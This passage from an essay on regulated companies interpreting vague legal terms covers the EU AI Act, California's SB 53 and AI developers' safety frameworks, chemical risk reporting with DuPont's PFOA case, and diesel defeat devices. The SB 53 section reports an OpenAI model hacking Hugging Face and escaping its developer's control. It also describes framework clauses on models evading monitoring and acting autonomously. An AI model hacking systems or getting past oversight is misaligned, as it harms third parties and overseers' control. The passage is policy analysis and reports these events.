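The omnibus postponed the rules for listed systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for safety components of products to August 2, 2028. Lawmakers cited the late arrival of technical standards, which tell providers how to meet the requirements, and the slow creation of national authorities. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. By then, the bodies had published one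 standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

The delay also enlarges another exception. A high-risk system on the market before the new date comes under the act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Lawmakers explained that, for products, one unit sold before the date covers later units of the same type and model. The provider of a hiring tool that went on sale in November 2027 could keep selling it without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as it did not change the design significantly.

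"Significant" is another vague term that the provider will be the first to interpret. Software companies update their products constantly, and retraining a ranking model on new data might change who gets an interview without changing what an engineer would call the design. Because the term is vague, outsiders also have one more innocent explanation to consider when a tool is missing from the database.

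### The SCHUFA ruling

The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on Article 6(3), but it has dealt with a company that said it only prepared other people's decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA for the data behind it. SCHUFA gave the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information to lenders, which made the decisions.

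The case depended on Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA had not made one and did not have to explain anything under the rules on automated decisions. The lender could not have explained the score either, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

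In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice held that producing the score is an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice also reasoned that SCHUFA's reading would leave a gap in people's protection, since companies could avoid the rule by having one firm calculate the score and another make the decision.

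This reasoning weakens any narrow reading that depends on who formally makes the decision. If employers nearly always rejected applicants near the bottom of the experience table, for instance, its vendor would find it harder to rely on such a reading. The ruling is about a different law, though, and SCHUFA's own scores would not qualify for the AI Act's exemption, because credit scoring is on the Annex III list and profiles people. The ruling is more likely to matter for tools that make no explicit judgment about anyone and whose providers say that a person makes the decision.

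Under the ruling, the effect on people also matters, while the New York City and California tests mainly concern how the employer organises its decisions. An authority can compare scores with decisions, and if a lender refuses 98 percent of applicants below a certain score, its claim to consider each applicant individually is hard to believe. But "draws strongly" is vague too. It is unclear whether a 70 percent refusal rate would be enough, and a careful lender may often agree with an accurate score, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued about Colorado's presumption.

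A credit bureau also doesn't control how lenders use its scores, although its own legal duties now depend on that use. It could ask lenders to promise in their contracts that the score will not be decisive, but a regulator would have to read their loan files to find out whether they had kept the promise.

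## AI developers' safety frameworks as law

California makes large developers of the most powerful AI models write much of the standard themselves, whereas in New York City, Colorado and the EU, lawmakers wrote the vague term and companies apply it. This is the last of the three forms of self-definition. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report with each new model. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following its framework, although a reasonable statement made in good faith is exempt. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

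### Who fixes which terms

| Question | Who answers it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which models count? | The statute | Those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations |
| Which developers need a framework? | The statute | Developers of such models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue |
| What is a catastrophic risk? | The statute | A foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in one incident of certain kinds |
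| How capable must a model be before it is dangerous? | The company | Its own thresholds |
| What safeguards does a dangerous model need? | The company | Its own list |
| When is the remaining risk acceptable? | The company | Its own judgment |

SB 53's fixed terms leave companies little room to decide whether the law covers them. Outsiders can work out roughly which companies it covers, so a missing framework would be an obvious violation, unlike a missing audit in New York City. Covered companies still have discretion over their risk thresholds, which SB 53 does not set. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes the law as requiring more transparency about how developers define and assess those thresholds.

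A definition set by the legislature can also be too narrow. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to the incident, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. The law generally requires developers to report that a model has escaped their control only if someone is killed or injured. A coalition of state attorneys general turned to older laws, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office listed consumer protection and data privacy statutes among those OpenAI may have violated.

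### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets risk levels and lists the safeguards for each. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, soon alleged that OpenAI had released the model without some of those safeguards and had therefore broken California's SB 53. OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident in our compliance", as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

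The disputed clause is in a table with columns for the capability that raises concern, the harm it could lead to and the safeguards. For a model with High cyber capability, the safeguards column includes "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" before large-scale use inside the company. Misalignment means that a model acts against its developer's intentions. The safeguards entry does not mention autonomy, but the harm column describes a model that could get past OpenAI's monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

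OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous. The company said it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model with both abilities, and that it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

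There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's reading. The safeguards are labeled "risk-specific" in the column heading, and under the framework staff are supposed to choose safeguards by working out how the harm could happen in the planned deployment. If the harm requires autonomy, protecting against it makes little sense for a model without autonomy.

The rest of the document supports the Midas Project's reading. The clause already contains one condition, large-scale internal use, and the drafters could have added autonomy as a second. An appendix lists ways to meet the misalignment standard, including showing through testing that the model cannot act autonomously. On OpenAI's reading, that option would be unnecessary, because the requirement would not apply to a model without autonomy. A separate entry on long-range autonomy also calls for a misalignment report on models that are High in any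 category. OpenAI's reading is wrong if that entry applies to all such models, and if it applies only to autonomous ones, it already covers the case OpenAI described and the disputed clause adds almost nothing.

The reading that fits best lies between the two. Under it, a High cyber model used widely inside OpenAI needs a documented case that misalignment risks are under control, and the company can make that case by proving that the model lacks autonomy. This is not conclusive, because the appendix calls its examples illustrative. Ten months before the dispute, the LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said the clause "probably" required misalignment safeguards for High cyber models. That interpretation supports the Midas Project, though the word "probably" supports OpenAI's claim that the wording was unclear.

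On this middle reading, the question is whether OpenAI had the proof. Its system card concedes that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also concedes that its monitoring of internal use, which checked activity only after the fact, would not have been adequate for a formal safeguards report. The other evidence was mixed:

- The model passed 80 percent of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, against 53 percent for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that its behaviour suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
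- US government testers saw it make progress on hard cyber tasks over tens of hours.
- The security firm Irregular found that it solved none of the challenges in a test of planning multi-stage attacks.
- OpenAI said its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

OpenAI also handled uncertainty differently for the two abilities. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of that ability. The two abilities overlap. One way to reach the High level is to automate complete cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and the framework's example of long-range autonomy is a cyberattack without human direction. A company that could not rule out the first would have had trouble ruling out the second.

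Under its reading, OpenAI did not have to make a case that it admits its monitoring could not have supported. This is some evidence that the reading was strategic. But OpenAI published both the reading and the weaknesses in its evidence on the day of release, when it could have kept quiet about them. No internal documents that would settle its motive have become public.

It is also unclear how much an author's intention should count when the author is the regulated company. If "our intended meaning" is decisive, a developer can hardly ever break its own framework. Courts often read an ambiguous contract term against the party that drafted it, but it is an open question whether they would do the same under SB 53.

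The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. No public ruling or penalty appears to have followed, so neither reading has official standing.

### How developers change their frameworks

A developer can amend its framework without anyone's permission. SB 53 requires it to review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The company first decides for itself whether a change is "material". For example, if OpenAI's note in the system card only explained what the clause had always meant, it changed nothing and OpenAI owed no justification. If the note narrowed the clause, it was an amendment, and the Midas Project could object that it came too late for a model already on sale.

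Developers were amending their frameworks before any law required them to explain the changes. On April 15, 2025, OpenAI issued the version that contains the disputed clause. OpenAI dropped the lower two of its four risk levels and, as it announced at the time, moved persuasion risks out of the framework. It also added a provision that lets it relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's and conclude that overall risk will not meaningfully rise.

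On May 14, 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, amended its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, so that one of its security standards no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic may have concluded that the original promise was impractical. But a company that narrows a promise just before it has to keep it gets the same result as one that interprets the promise narrowly afterwards, although an amendment leaves a public record.

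OpenAI made a larger change in May 2026, after the Codex dispute, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and named it as its framework under California law. The new document does not contain the disputed clause. OpenAI (2026) described the older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, including practices "that go beyond current legal requirements".

The new document is less specific than the old one. Its middle level for cyber risk repeats much of the old definition of High but does not list the safeguards that level triggers. Instead, OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures that reduce risk to acceptable levels. Under the old framework, OpenAI had to "halt further development" at the highest cyber level until it had specified suitable safeguards. Under the new one, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable. That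 promise covers use inside the company only "in some cases".

OpenAI may be making its legal promises harder to break. It also wrote the new document to satisfy both California and the EU, which is a more ordinary explanation, and the document covers some subjects that the old one left out, such as harmful manipulation. The old framework still has some legal force, because the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to what OpenAI says about following that framework.

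OpenAI's old promise to halt was tested in August 2026, when the company suspected that its next model, Astra, had reached "Critical", the highest cyber level in its framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold and let some Astra work continue under stricter security. Whether this counts as halting depends on whether the new security rules were the framework's "specified safeguards", and OpenAI again decided that for itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that the model was Critical. In the April 2025 framework, OpenAI had said it expected to update the document before any model reached that level, but in mid-August it was still describing the revision as future work.

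### An outside check on the word "low"

Anthropic rates some of its risks in words rather than numbers. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of catastrophe from its models acting on their own to be "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It noted that the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating, which suggests that the two phrases differ little. SB 53 defines neither phrase, and without numbers an outsider can only ask whether the evidence supports the wording.

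Anthropic has allowed outside review. Bowman and colleagues published their 2025 report with two reviews, an internal one and an independent one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

METR therefore accepted Anthropic's risk rating but not the reasons for it, and the reasons matter more in the long run. If the risk is low because the models are limited, the rating will stop being accurate as they improve. A rating that rests on good safeguards might stay accurate for longer. Someone who read only the published report could not have known about the withheld examples.

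Such reviews can also change what a company writes. METR (2026) reviewed a different section of Anthropic's February report, on the risk that AI automates AI research, and then issued an updated review, expecting Anthropic to revise its public text to match. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) extended the approach to AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But these companies took part voluntarily. METR cannot order a company to give it access or correct a rating, and a company with more to hide could decline.

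### New York, Illinois and the EU

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting with those that New York and Illinois have since passed. New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027. Like California's law, it relies on frameworks that developers write for themselves, but it gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident, where California usually allows 15 days. It also creates a state office to oversee developers. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Unreasonable" is as vague as anything in OpenAI's framework, but a court would have made the final decision on its meaning. The governor negotiated a final version closer to California's law.

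Illinois adds a yearly outside audit. An auditor checking OpenAI's compliance in early 2026 would have had to decide what the cyber clause required and whether substitute tests were enough to show that a model lacked autonomy. OpenAI might also have clarified the clause earlier if it had expected the question. But the audit compares conduct with promises, so it works best when the promises are specific. It is much easier to establish whether a company built a particular safeguard before wide internal use than to fail it because its measures were not "appropriate". A developer that chooses and pays its auditor also has some influence over it. In New York City, some companies shelved the reports of auditors they had hired.

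Earlier California proposals also included outside audits, but the law firm Steptoe notes that the final law left them out. Winshell's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. Lobbying over the text is not capture through interpretation, but it removed the outside auditors, the people most likely to challenge a company's interpretation. Lawmakers are now trying again with a bill, reported in December 2026, that would station independent safety auditors inside the companies building the most advanced models (PYMNTS, *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs*, 2026).

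The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI signed it in 2025, CIO Dive reports. Each signatory writes its own framework and sets its own risk levels, but the code requires the framework to cover four risks: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also send their frameworks and their reports on each model to the European Commission, which can therefore see more of a company's reasoning than the public can.

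The code still leaves much for the company to fill in. METR's (2025) example framework, based mainly on the code, has placeholders where a developer would put its own content. OpenAI's new framework lets it skip a scheduled update to a model's report if it considers the model "similarly safe or safer", and OpenAI makes the initial comparison.

### Whether companies should write the standard

Supporters of this design argue that developers know their models best and that the field changes too quickly for a statute to keep up. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The bill followed Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of a stricter one. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, traces SB 53 to the "trust, but verify" principle of a working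 group that Newsom convened.

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face hack is good evidence for the argument about speed. Within weeks, the company had isolated its riskier computing from the internet and begun monitoring far more of its training, including the internal activity of its models. It estimates that the monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. No legislature could have written those requirements in 2025. The Codex dispute also supports the design in one respect, since the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise only because OpenAI had published a specific one.

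The main problem is that an attorney general can prove a company broke a precise promise, but a company that promises only appropriate measures can defend almost anything it does. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) analysed OpenAI's framework and reached the conclusion in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly criticised the framework's central standard, which requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, a phrase that would fit any level of danger.

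The penalty does little to offset this. If keeping a promise costs a developer $5 million in computing power and staff time, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, breaking the promise once is cheaper even if the developer is certain to be caught, although customers and the press may punish it too. A larger fine would make companies take their existing promises more seriously, but it would also give them more reason to write vague ones. In the cleaning-spray example, a bigger penalty could only push the company towards testing, because the company, unlike an AI developer, could not rewrite the rules that bind it.

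Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that SB 53 sets a very low floor because it only requires companies to adopt a plan of their choice, be honest about it and change it as needed. California could raise that floor and still leave the technical details to developers. It could require each framework to name the tests and safeguards for each risk level, so that a promise of "appropriate" ones would not be enough. It could also provide that a clarification of a framework applies only to models released afterward. OpenAI could then still have clarified its framework in February 2026, but the clarification would not have covered GPT-5.3-Codex.

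## Chemical companies and "substantial risk"

A chemical company is the first to judge which of its findings fall under section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act, but it cannot rewrite the section as an AI developer can rewrite its safety framework. The section took effect in January 1977, and lawsuits and audits have since exposed some of what companies did not report.

Anyone who makes, processes or distributes a chemical must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a "substantial risk" to health or the environment. The only exception is if they know that EPA already has adequate information. Auer, Kover and colleagues (2016), former EPA officials, explain in *Toxic Substances* that manufacturers had been slow to disclose dangers, such as those of vinyl chloride,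 which caused a rare liver cancer in workers.

Companies judge for themselves whether a risk is "substantial," so outsiders can infer little when a company reports nothing. The company may have found nothing, or it may have studies that its staff judged not substantial enough to report.

### How EPA explained the phrase

EPA gave companies early guidance in its *Statement of Interpretation and Enforcement Policy; Notification of Substantial Risk* (1978), which described a substantial risk as one "of considerable concern" because of how serious the effect is and how likely it is to occur. That phrase is also vague, but EPA told companies how to weigh the two factors. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) restates that the more serious the effect, the less it matters how many people are exposed. For cancer and birth defects, an animal study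 can be enough by itself because EPA assumes exposure.

Some companies were using a stricter test. EPA wrote in 1991 that companies in recent enforcement cases appeared to be "wrongly discounting" serious findings after a "weight-of-the-evidence" assessment. Suppose a company has four rat studies of a solvent, and one of them finds extra tumours. Its toxicologists may reasonably conclude from all four that the solvent probably does not cause cancer. But the legal test is only whether the information reasonably supports a conclusion of risk, and one positive study can meet it even if later work contradicts that study. EPA wanted companies to report such findings so that it could weigh the evidence itself.

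Companies may read the term narrowly without a strategic motive, because toxicologists learn to weigh all the evidence before they reach a conclusion. But if a company applies this method only to alarming results, the effect can only be fewer reports. The companies alleged that EPA had changed its interpretation and made them liable for conduct that had seemed lawful. EPA denied this. EPA had the better argument on animal studies, because "reasonably supports" plainly requires less than proof.

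Employees provide one check on the company's judgment. Under EPA's *Reporting Requirements*, a company's internal procedure for these notices must include telling employees who raised a finding whether the company reported it and, if it did not, that they have a protected right to report it themselves.

### An amnesty for old files

A company that decided its old reading had been too narrow faced a penalty of up to $25,000 a day, and EPA held that the violation continued until the company reported. For a study left unreported for ten years, the theoretical maximum was about $91 million. Companies told EPA that penalties on this scale discouraged them from searching their files at all.

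EPA responded in February 1991 with a one-time amnesty, the Compliance Audit Program. A company that registered by May had until late October to search its files and hand in whatever it should have reported. It would pay $15,000 for each study of effects in people and $6,000 for any other study, up to $1 million in total. EPA would seek no further penalty for reporting those studies late, but the company had to give up its right to a hearing and agree that every study it handed in counted as a violation. EPA warned that it would actively pursue violations by companies that stayed out.

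EPA (2005) later noted that several companies paid the full $1 million. At the programme's prices, each of them must have handed in at least 67 studies, or at least 167 if none concerned effects in people. The companies already had these studies on file and reported them when the cost of doing so changed, so the number submitted gives some idea of how many they had held back under their old readings of "substantial risk".

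The number is too high if companies handed in doubtful studies to be safe, and they had good reason to. A company with a doubtful ten-year-old study could pay $6,000 to include it or risk a penalty of up to $91 million. Paying was cheaper if the chance of the maximum penalty was above about 1 in 15,000. If EPA would have asked for only a thirtieth of the maximum, paying was still cheaper at any chance above about 1 in 500. A company that had already reached the $1 million cap could add more studies at no extra cost. Companies had to agree that each study was a violation in order to take part, and nobody had to judge the studies one by one, so the agreement doesn't show that the number is right.

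But the programme also missed studies. Some companies may have stayed out, and those that joined still decided for themselves what was reportable. Under their agreement with EPA, they were to use the 1978 statement and leave out anything it did not cover. Such an amnesty therefore shows how much a company's reading has changed, but the new reading may still be too narrow. To correct for both overcounting and undercounting, independent toxicologists would have to judge a random sample of the studies that companies submitted and a sample of those they kept back.

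The programme gave EPA information that it would otherwise have struggled to find, but it was generous to companies that had read the law narrowly. These late reporters paid at most $1 million, while competitors that had reported promptly had drawn regulators' attention to their products years earlier. EPA presumably stressed that the offer was one-time only because companies that expect another amnesty have little reason to report on time.

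Questions from companies thinking of joining also exposed a flaw in the 1978 statement. It told companies to report "widespread and previously unsuspected distribution" of a chemical in soil, water or air, but did not mention whether the chemical was harmful. In June 1991 EPA suspended this part and told companies to follow the words of the statute instead. EPA (1993) conceded that the wording might be unclear and could lead to over-reporting, and that deciding what to report takes "a certain degree of judgment". The agency did not finish the replacement until 2003.

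### DuPont and the 1981 blood tests

DuPont took part in the amnesty and settled with EPA under it in 1996. But it had withheld evidence about PFOA, a chemical it had used since 1951 in connection with Teflon products at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. EPA described this history in a 2005 memo.

In 1981 DuPont studied pregnant workers and their babies and found the first direct human evidence that PFOA passes from mother to fetus. By 1987 it understood that tap water in homes near the plant contained more PFOA than DuPont's own community guideline of one part per billion. Further tests in 1988 and 1991 confirmed this. DuPont reported neither finding. In 1997 EPA asked for "known toxicological information" about PFOA under the plant's hazardous waste permit, and DuPont's reply left out the 1981 results. EPA learned of them in March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained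 the documents in a class action over contaminated drinking water.

EPA filed a complaint against DuPont in July 2004. Within weeks, DuPont had blood test results from twelve people living near the plant. Their PFOA levels ranged from 15.7 to 128 parts per billion, compared with a national average of about 5. DuPont did not send these results to EPA either, and Bilott sent them in September. EPA counted the company as only ten days late, but by then DuPont almost certainly knew what EPA considered reportable about PFOA.

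DuPont argued that the 1981 results merely confirmed animal data it had already submitted, and that they were not conclusive evidence of a substantial risk. The first argument relies on the exception for information that EPA already has. But EPA had no human data on the point, and a regulator can learn things from a finding in pregnant women that it cannot learn from one in rats. The second argument fails because the text of the law does not require conclusive evidence.

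DuPont had a better defence on the tap water. EPA's statements and agreements during the amnesty had left it unclear what companies had to report about contamination. The judge wrote of "great difficulty making sense" of the documents, and denied DuPont's request to decide the claim in its favour without a hearing. EPA agreed to seek penalties for the water data only for 1992 to 1996, and acknowledged that it might recover nothing.

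The possible penalty for the 1981 results alone varied widely. The full daily maximum applied only if DuPont's silence had directly disrupted EPA's ability to deal with a risk. Otherwise, EPA's policy was to divide the amount by 30. A five-year time limit might also have excluded most of the days or barred the whole claim.

| Days that count | Full daily maximum | One thirtieth of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
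| Every day from June 1981 to March 2001 | $183.8 million | $6.1 million |
| Only days in the five years before the complaint | $16.6 million | $0.6 million |

In December 2005 the two sides settled all eight claims, seven of them under section 8(e). DuPont paid a $10.25 million penalty and promised $6.25 million for projects, mostly research into whether some of its other products break down into PFOA. The penalty was the largest administrative penalty EPA had ever obtained, but it was less than 6 percent of the theoretical maximum for the 1981 results. DuPont admitted no liability, and a spokesperson said the company had interpreted the reporting requirements differently from EPA, according to *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005). Because the case settled, no judge decided which interpretation was right.

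The evidence that DuPont's reading was strategic is fairly strong, though circumstantial. DuPont had set its own limit for PFOA in drinking water, found that people's tap water exceeded it, and told EPA nothing. This isn't conclusive, because a company can set a cautious limit without thinking that every breach is a substantial risk. The 1997 reply is harder to explain, because EPA had asked directly for toxicological information, so DuPont did not have to decide whether the risk was substantial.

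EPA also concluded, using its standard method for reporting duties, that the economic benefit of the violations was much smaller than the penalty. That method probably covers little more than the expense of preparing a report. The larger benefit of not reporting would come from selling a product for years before regulators and neighbours learn of a danger, and that is much harder to estimate. The company in the cleaning-spray example saves only the cost of the tests, whereas a company that already has bad results may lose the product if it reports them.

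### What 3M paid for coming forward

In April 2006 EPA settled with 3M, another large chemical manufacturer, for violations that it had disclosed voluntarily. 3M had reviewed 28 business units and facilities under an audit agreement with EPA. It paid $1,521,481 for 244 counts, according to Environmental Protection's *3M To Pay $1.5 Million Penalty For TSCA Violations* (2006). That is about $6,200 a count, close to the penalty for an animal study under the 1991 amnesty. DuPont paid about $1.3 million for each of its eight counts.

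The two figures are only loosely comparable. DuPont's average reflects one exceptionally serious claim, and 3M's counts included breaches of other duties in the act. EPA made findings on the substance of only ten of 3M's 244 counts, and 3M neither admitted nor denied them, so that total, like the amnesty's, is not a tally of proven violations. But the contrast still gives other companies a reason to search their files. That reason is weakest for a company with one very damaging study, because a small penalty does not protect it from regulation or from lawsuits by people the chemical has harmed.

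### Reporting since the settlements

The DuPont case seems to have changed what other companies did. Between the July 2004 complaint and the settlement, EPA received significantly more section 8(e) notices and "For Your Information" submissions, which companies and others sent voluntarily although the information did not reach the reporting threshold. EPA had revised its guidance a year before the complaint, so the threat of a penalty is a likelier cause than the guidance, though EPA had an interest in crediting its own case. The additional voluntary reports look like the over-compliance that Calfee and Craswell predict when a penalty is large and the legal boundary is uncertain.

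The revised guidance, EPA's *TSCA Section 8(e); Notification of Substantial Risk; Policy Clarification and Reporting Guidance* (2003), narrowed the duty to report contamination. A company must report widespread, previously unsuspected contamination if the chemical is "known to cause serious adverse effects" and there has been, or probably will be, widespread or significant exposure. The change answered a fair complaint about the 1978 wording, but it could also reward companies for not knowing whether a chemical is harmful. A company that finds an untested chemical in a town's water can argue that nobody knows it to be harmful, and the company is often the only one in a position to find out. This gap could matter for many PFAS, the large family of persistent chemicals that includes PFOA.

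This is weak evidence of capture through interpretation. Companies' questions prompted the revision, and the result suited them. But in 1993 EPA had rejected a more valuable request from some companies, which wanted never to have to report a chemical at levels below EPA's drinking water limits or any similar threshold. EPA replied that the same amount can pose very different risks in different circumstances. Its officials gave a similar answer about "unreasonable risk", the phrase that limits which chemicals EPA itself may restrict. *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, had urged EPA to set criteria for that phrase. It cited cyclohexanone, which harmed the fetuses of laboratory animals and to which more than 839,000 workers were exposed. EPA had found the risk too small to act on. A company might wonder why it should report a risk as substantial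 if EPA would not act on it, but the law requires reports so that EPA can decide whether to act.

The duty has still produced a great deal of information. Auer and colleagues report that EPA had received more than 20,000 notices by 2016. Notices in the late 1990s first drew EPA's attention to PFOS, a PFAS chemical in stain repellents that had spread through people and wildlife worldwide. The US manufacturer then agreed to stop making it.

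EPA posted 481 of companies' notices in 2017 but temporarily stopped posting them in January 2019, and by November 2021 it had withheld reports on 1,240 chemicals, according to The Intercept's *EPA Withheld Reports of Substantial Risk Posed by 1,240 Chemicals* (2021). *Lawsuit to Excavate 1,200+ Buried Industry Chemical Hazard Reports*, from PEER, a group that represents public employees, alleges that the notices were also missing from any easily searchable internal database, so EPA's own scientists had trouble using them to assess the same chemicals. Published notices also help define the vague term "substantial risk" because they show which findings other companies considered substantial. Without them, a company deciding whether to report a new rat study had less to compare it with, and outsiders were less likely to notice when one manufacturer had reported a danger that another maker of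 the same chemical had not.

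## Carmakers and the exception for "protecting the engine"

Chemical companies interpreted "substantial risk" themselves, and nobody had to approve their interpretation in advance. Carmakers have less freedom, because a national authority must approve the design of a new model before it can be sold in the European Union. An official can therefore reject a self-serving interpretation before any car reaches the road. Yet for more than a decade, authorities approved diesel cars on the basis of an interpretation that the EU's highest court later rejected.

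### The ban and how carmakers read it

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 715/2007* (2007) limits the nitrogen oxides (NOx) that a car may emit, because these gases damage people's health. The limit for diesel cars is 180 milligrams per kilometre under the Euro 5 standard and 80 under the later Euro 6. Until 2017, authorities checked compliance only in a laboratory, at between 20 and 30°C. To stop carmakers from designing cars just to pass this test, the regulation bans "defeat devices". A defeat device senses something such as temperature or speed to adjust the emission controls, and makes them less effective in conditions drivers can reasonably expect in normal use.

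The ban has three exceptions. One covers devices that work only while the engine starts, and another covers conditions that the test largely includes. The third applies when a carmaker needs the device to protect the engine "against damage or accident and for safe operation of the vehicle".

Most diesel cars reduce NOx by feeding some of their exhaust back into the engine through a valve. The recirculated gas contains little oxygen and lowers the combustion temperature, so less NOx forms. But recirculation also produces more soot. In cold weather, moisture condenses in the valve and pipes and traps the soot, which can eventually block them. Carmakers therefore programmed engines to recirculate less exhaust when the air was cold. The temperature range in which the system works fully is called a thermal window.

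The Court of Justice of the European Union's *GSMB Invest* (2022) concerned a Volkswagen whose software recirculated exhaust gas at the full rate, to reduce emissions, only between 15 and 33°C and below an altitude of 1,000 metres. Outside this window, recirculation fell gradually to zero. The dealer objected that the software measured the air entering the engine, which is about 5°C warmer than the air outside. By its account, recirculation continued at the full rate down to 10°C outside and stopped at −5°C, so it would have fallen to two thirds of the full rate at 5°C and one third at 0°C. The average annual temperature is 10.4°C in Germany and about 9°C in the UK.

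A carmaker could defend such a window by arguing that "normal" use meant the conditions of the laboratory test, so the window was not a defeat device. Or it could accept that the window was a defeat device and argue that the engine exception allowed it, because soot would otherwise damage the engine. The Volkswagen's window covered the whole temperature range of the test with a few degrees to spare on each side. This looks suspicious but doesn't prove bad faith, because engineers naturally tune an engine carefully for the conditions in which it has to pass.

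The software that made Volkswagen notorious in September 2015 instead recognised the test itself and switched to a cleaner mode while it ran. Neither argument could justify this, since an engine at 25°C needs the same protection in a laboratory as on a road. In a French case, Volkswagen argued in its defence that the cleaner mode sometimes also came on in ordinary driving. The Court of Justice held in December 2020 that occasional use on the road did not make the device lawful, according to the law firm Sidley's newsletter, *Environmental Update* (2021).

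### What governments measured in 2016

After the scandal, several governments tested other companies' cars. The UK Department for Transport's *Vehicle Emissions Testing Programme* (2016) covered 37 popular diesel models. The department took the cars from hire fleets so that manufacturers could not prepare them.

| | Euro 5 | Euro 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 18 | 19 |
| Legal limit in the laboratory test | 180 mg/km | 80 mg/km |
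| Average NOx on the road | 1,135 mg/km | 500 mg/km |
| Best result on the road | About 3 times the limit | Less than twice the limit |
| Worst result on the road | About 10 times the limit | More than 12 times the limit |

To look for software like Volkswagen's, the department ran the test cycle with its high-speed part first. A Skoda, made by the Volkswagen Group, then emitted far more NOx because its software no longer detected the test. The department found no such software in other companies' cars.

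The road figures do not show how much of the excess came from thermal windows, because traffic, driving style and weather also varied. The department's test track gives a better comparison, because drivers there followed the same speeds as in the laboratory with the engine already warm. On the track, Euro 5 cars emitted on average more than five times as much NOx as in the laboratory. The measuring equipment and a passenger added about 220 kilograms, which the department estimated could raise emissions by 10 percent at most. Cars tested on colder days generally emitted more, and manufacturers told the department that their NOx controls were less effective in the cold.

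The *Report of the Inspection Commission "Volkswagen"* describes 56 measurements that Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) made on 53 models. Some of the tests repeated the laboratory cycle at 10°C. In one of these, a new Volkswagen Touran emitted 147 mg/km against its limit of 80. That excess is much smaller than in the worst British results, but it appeared only 10 degrees below the official temperature range.

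### What the approving authorities knew

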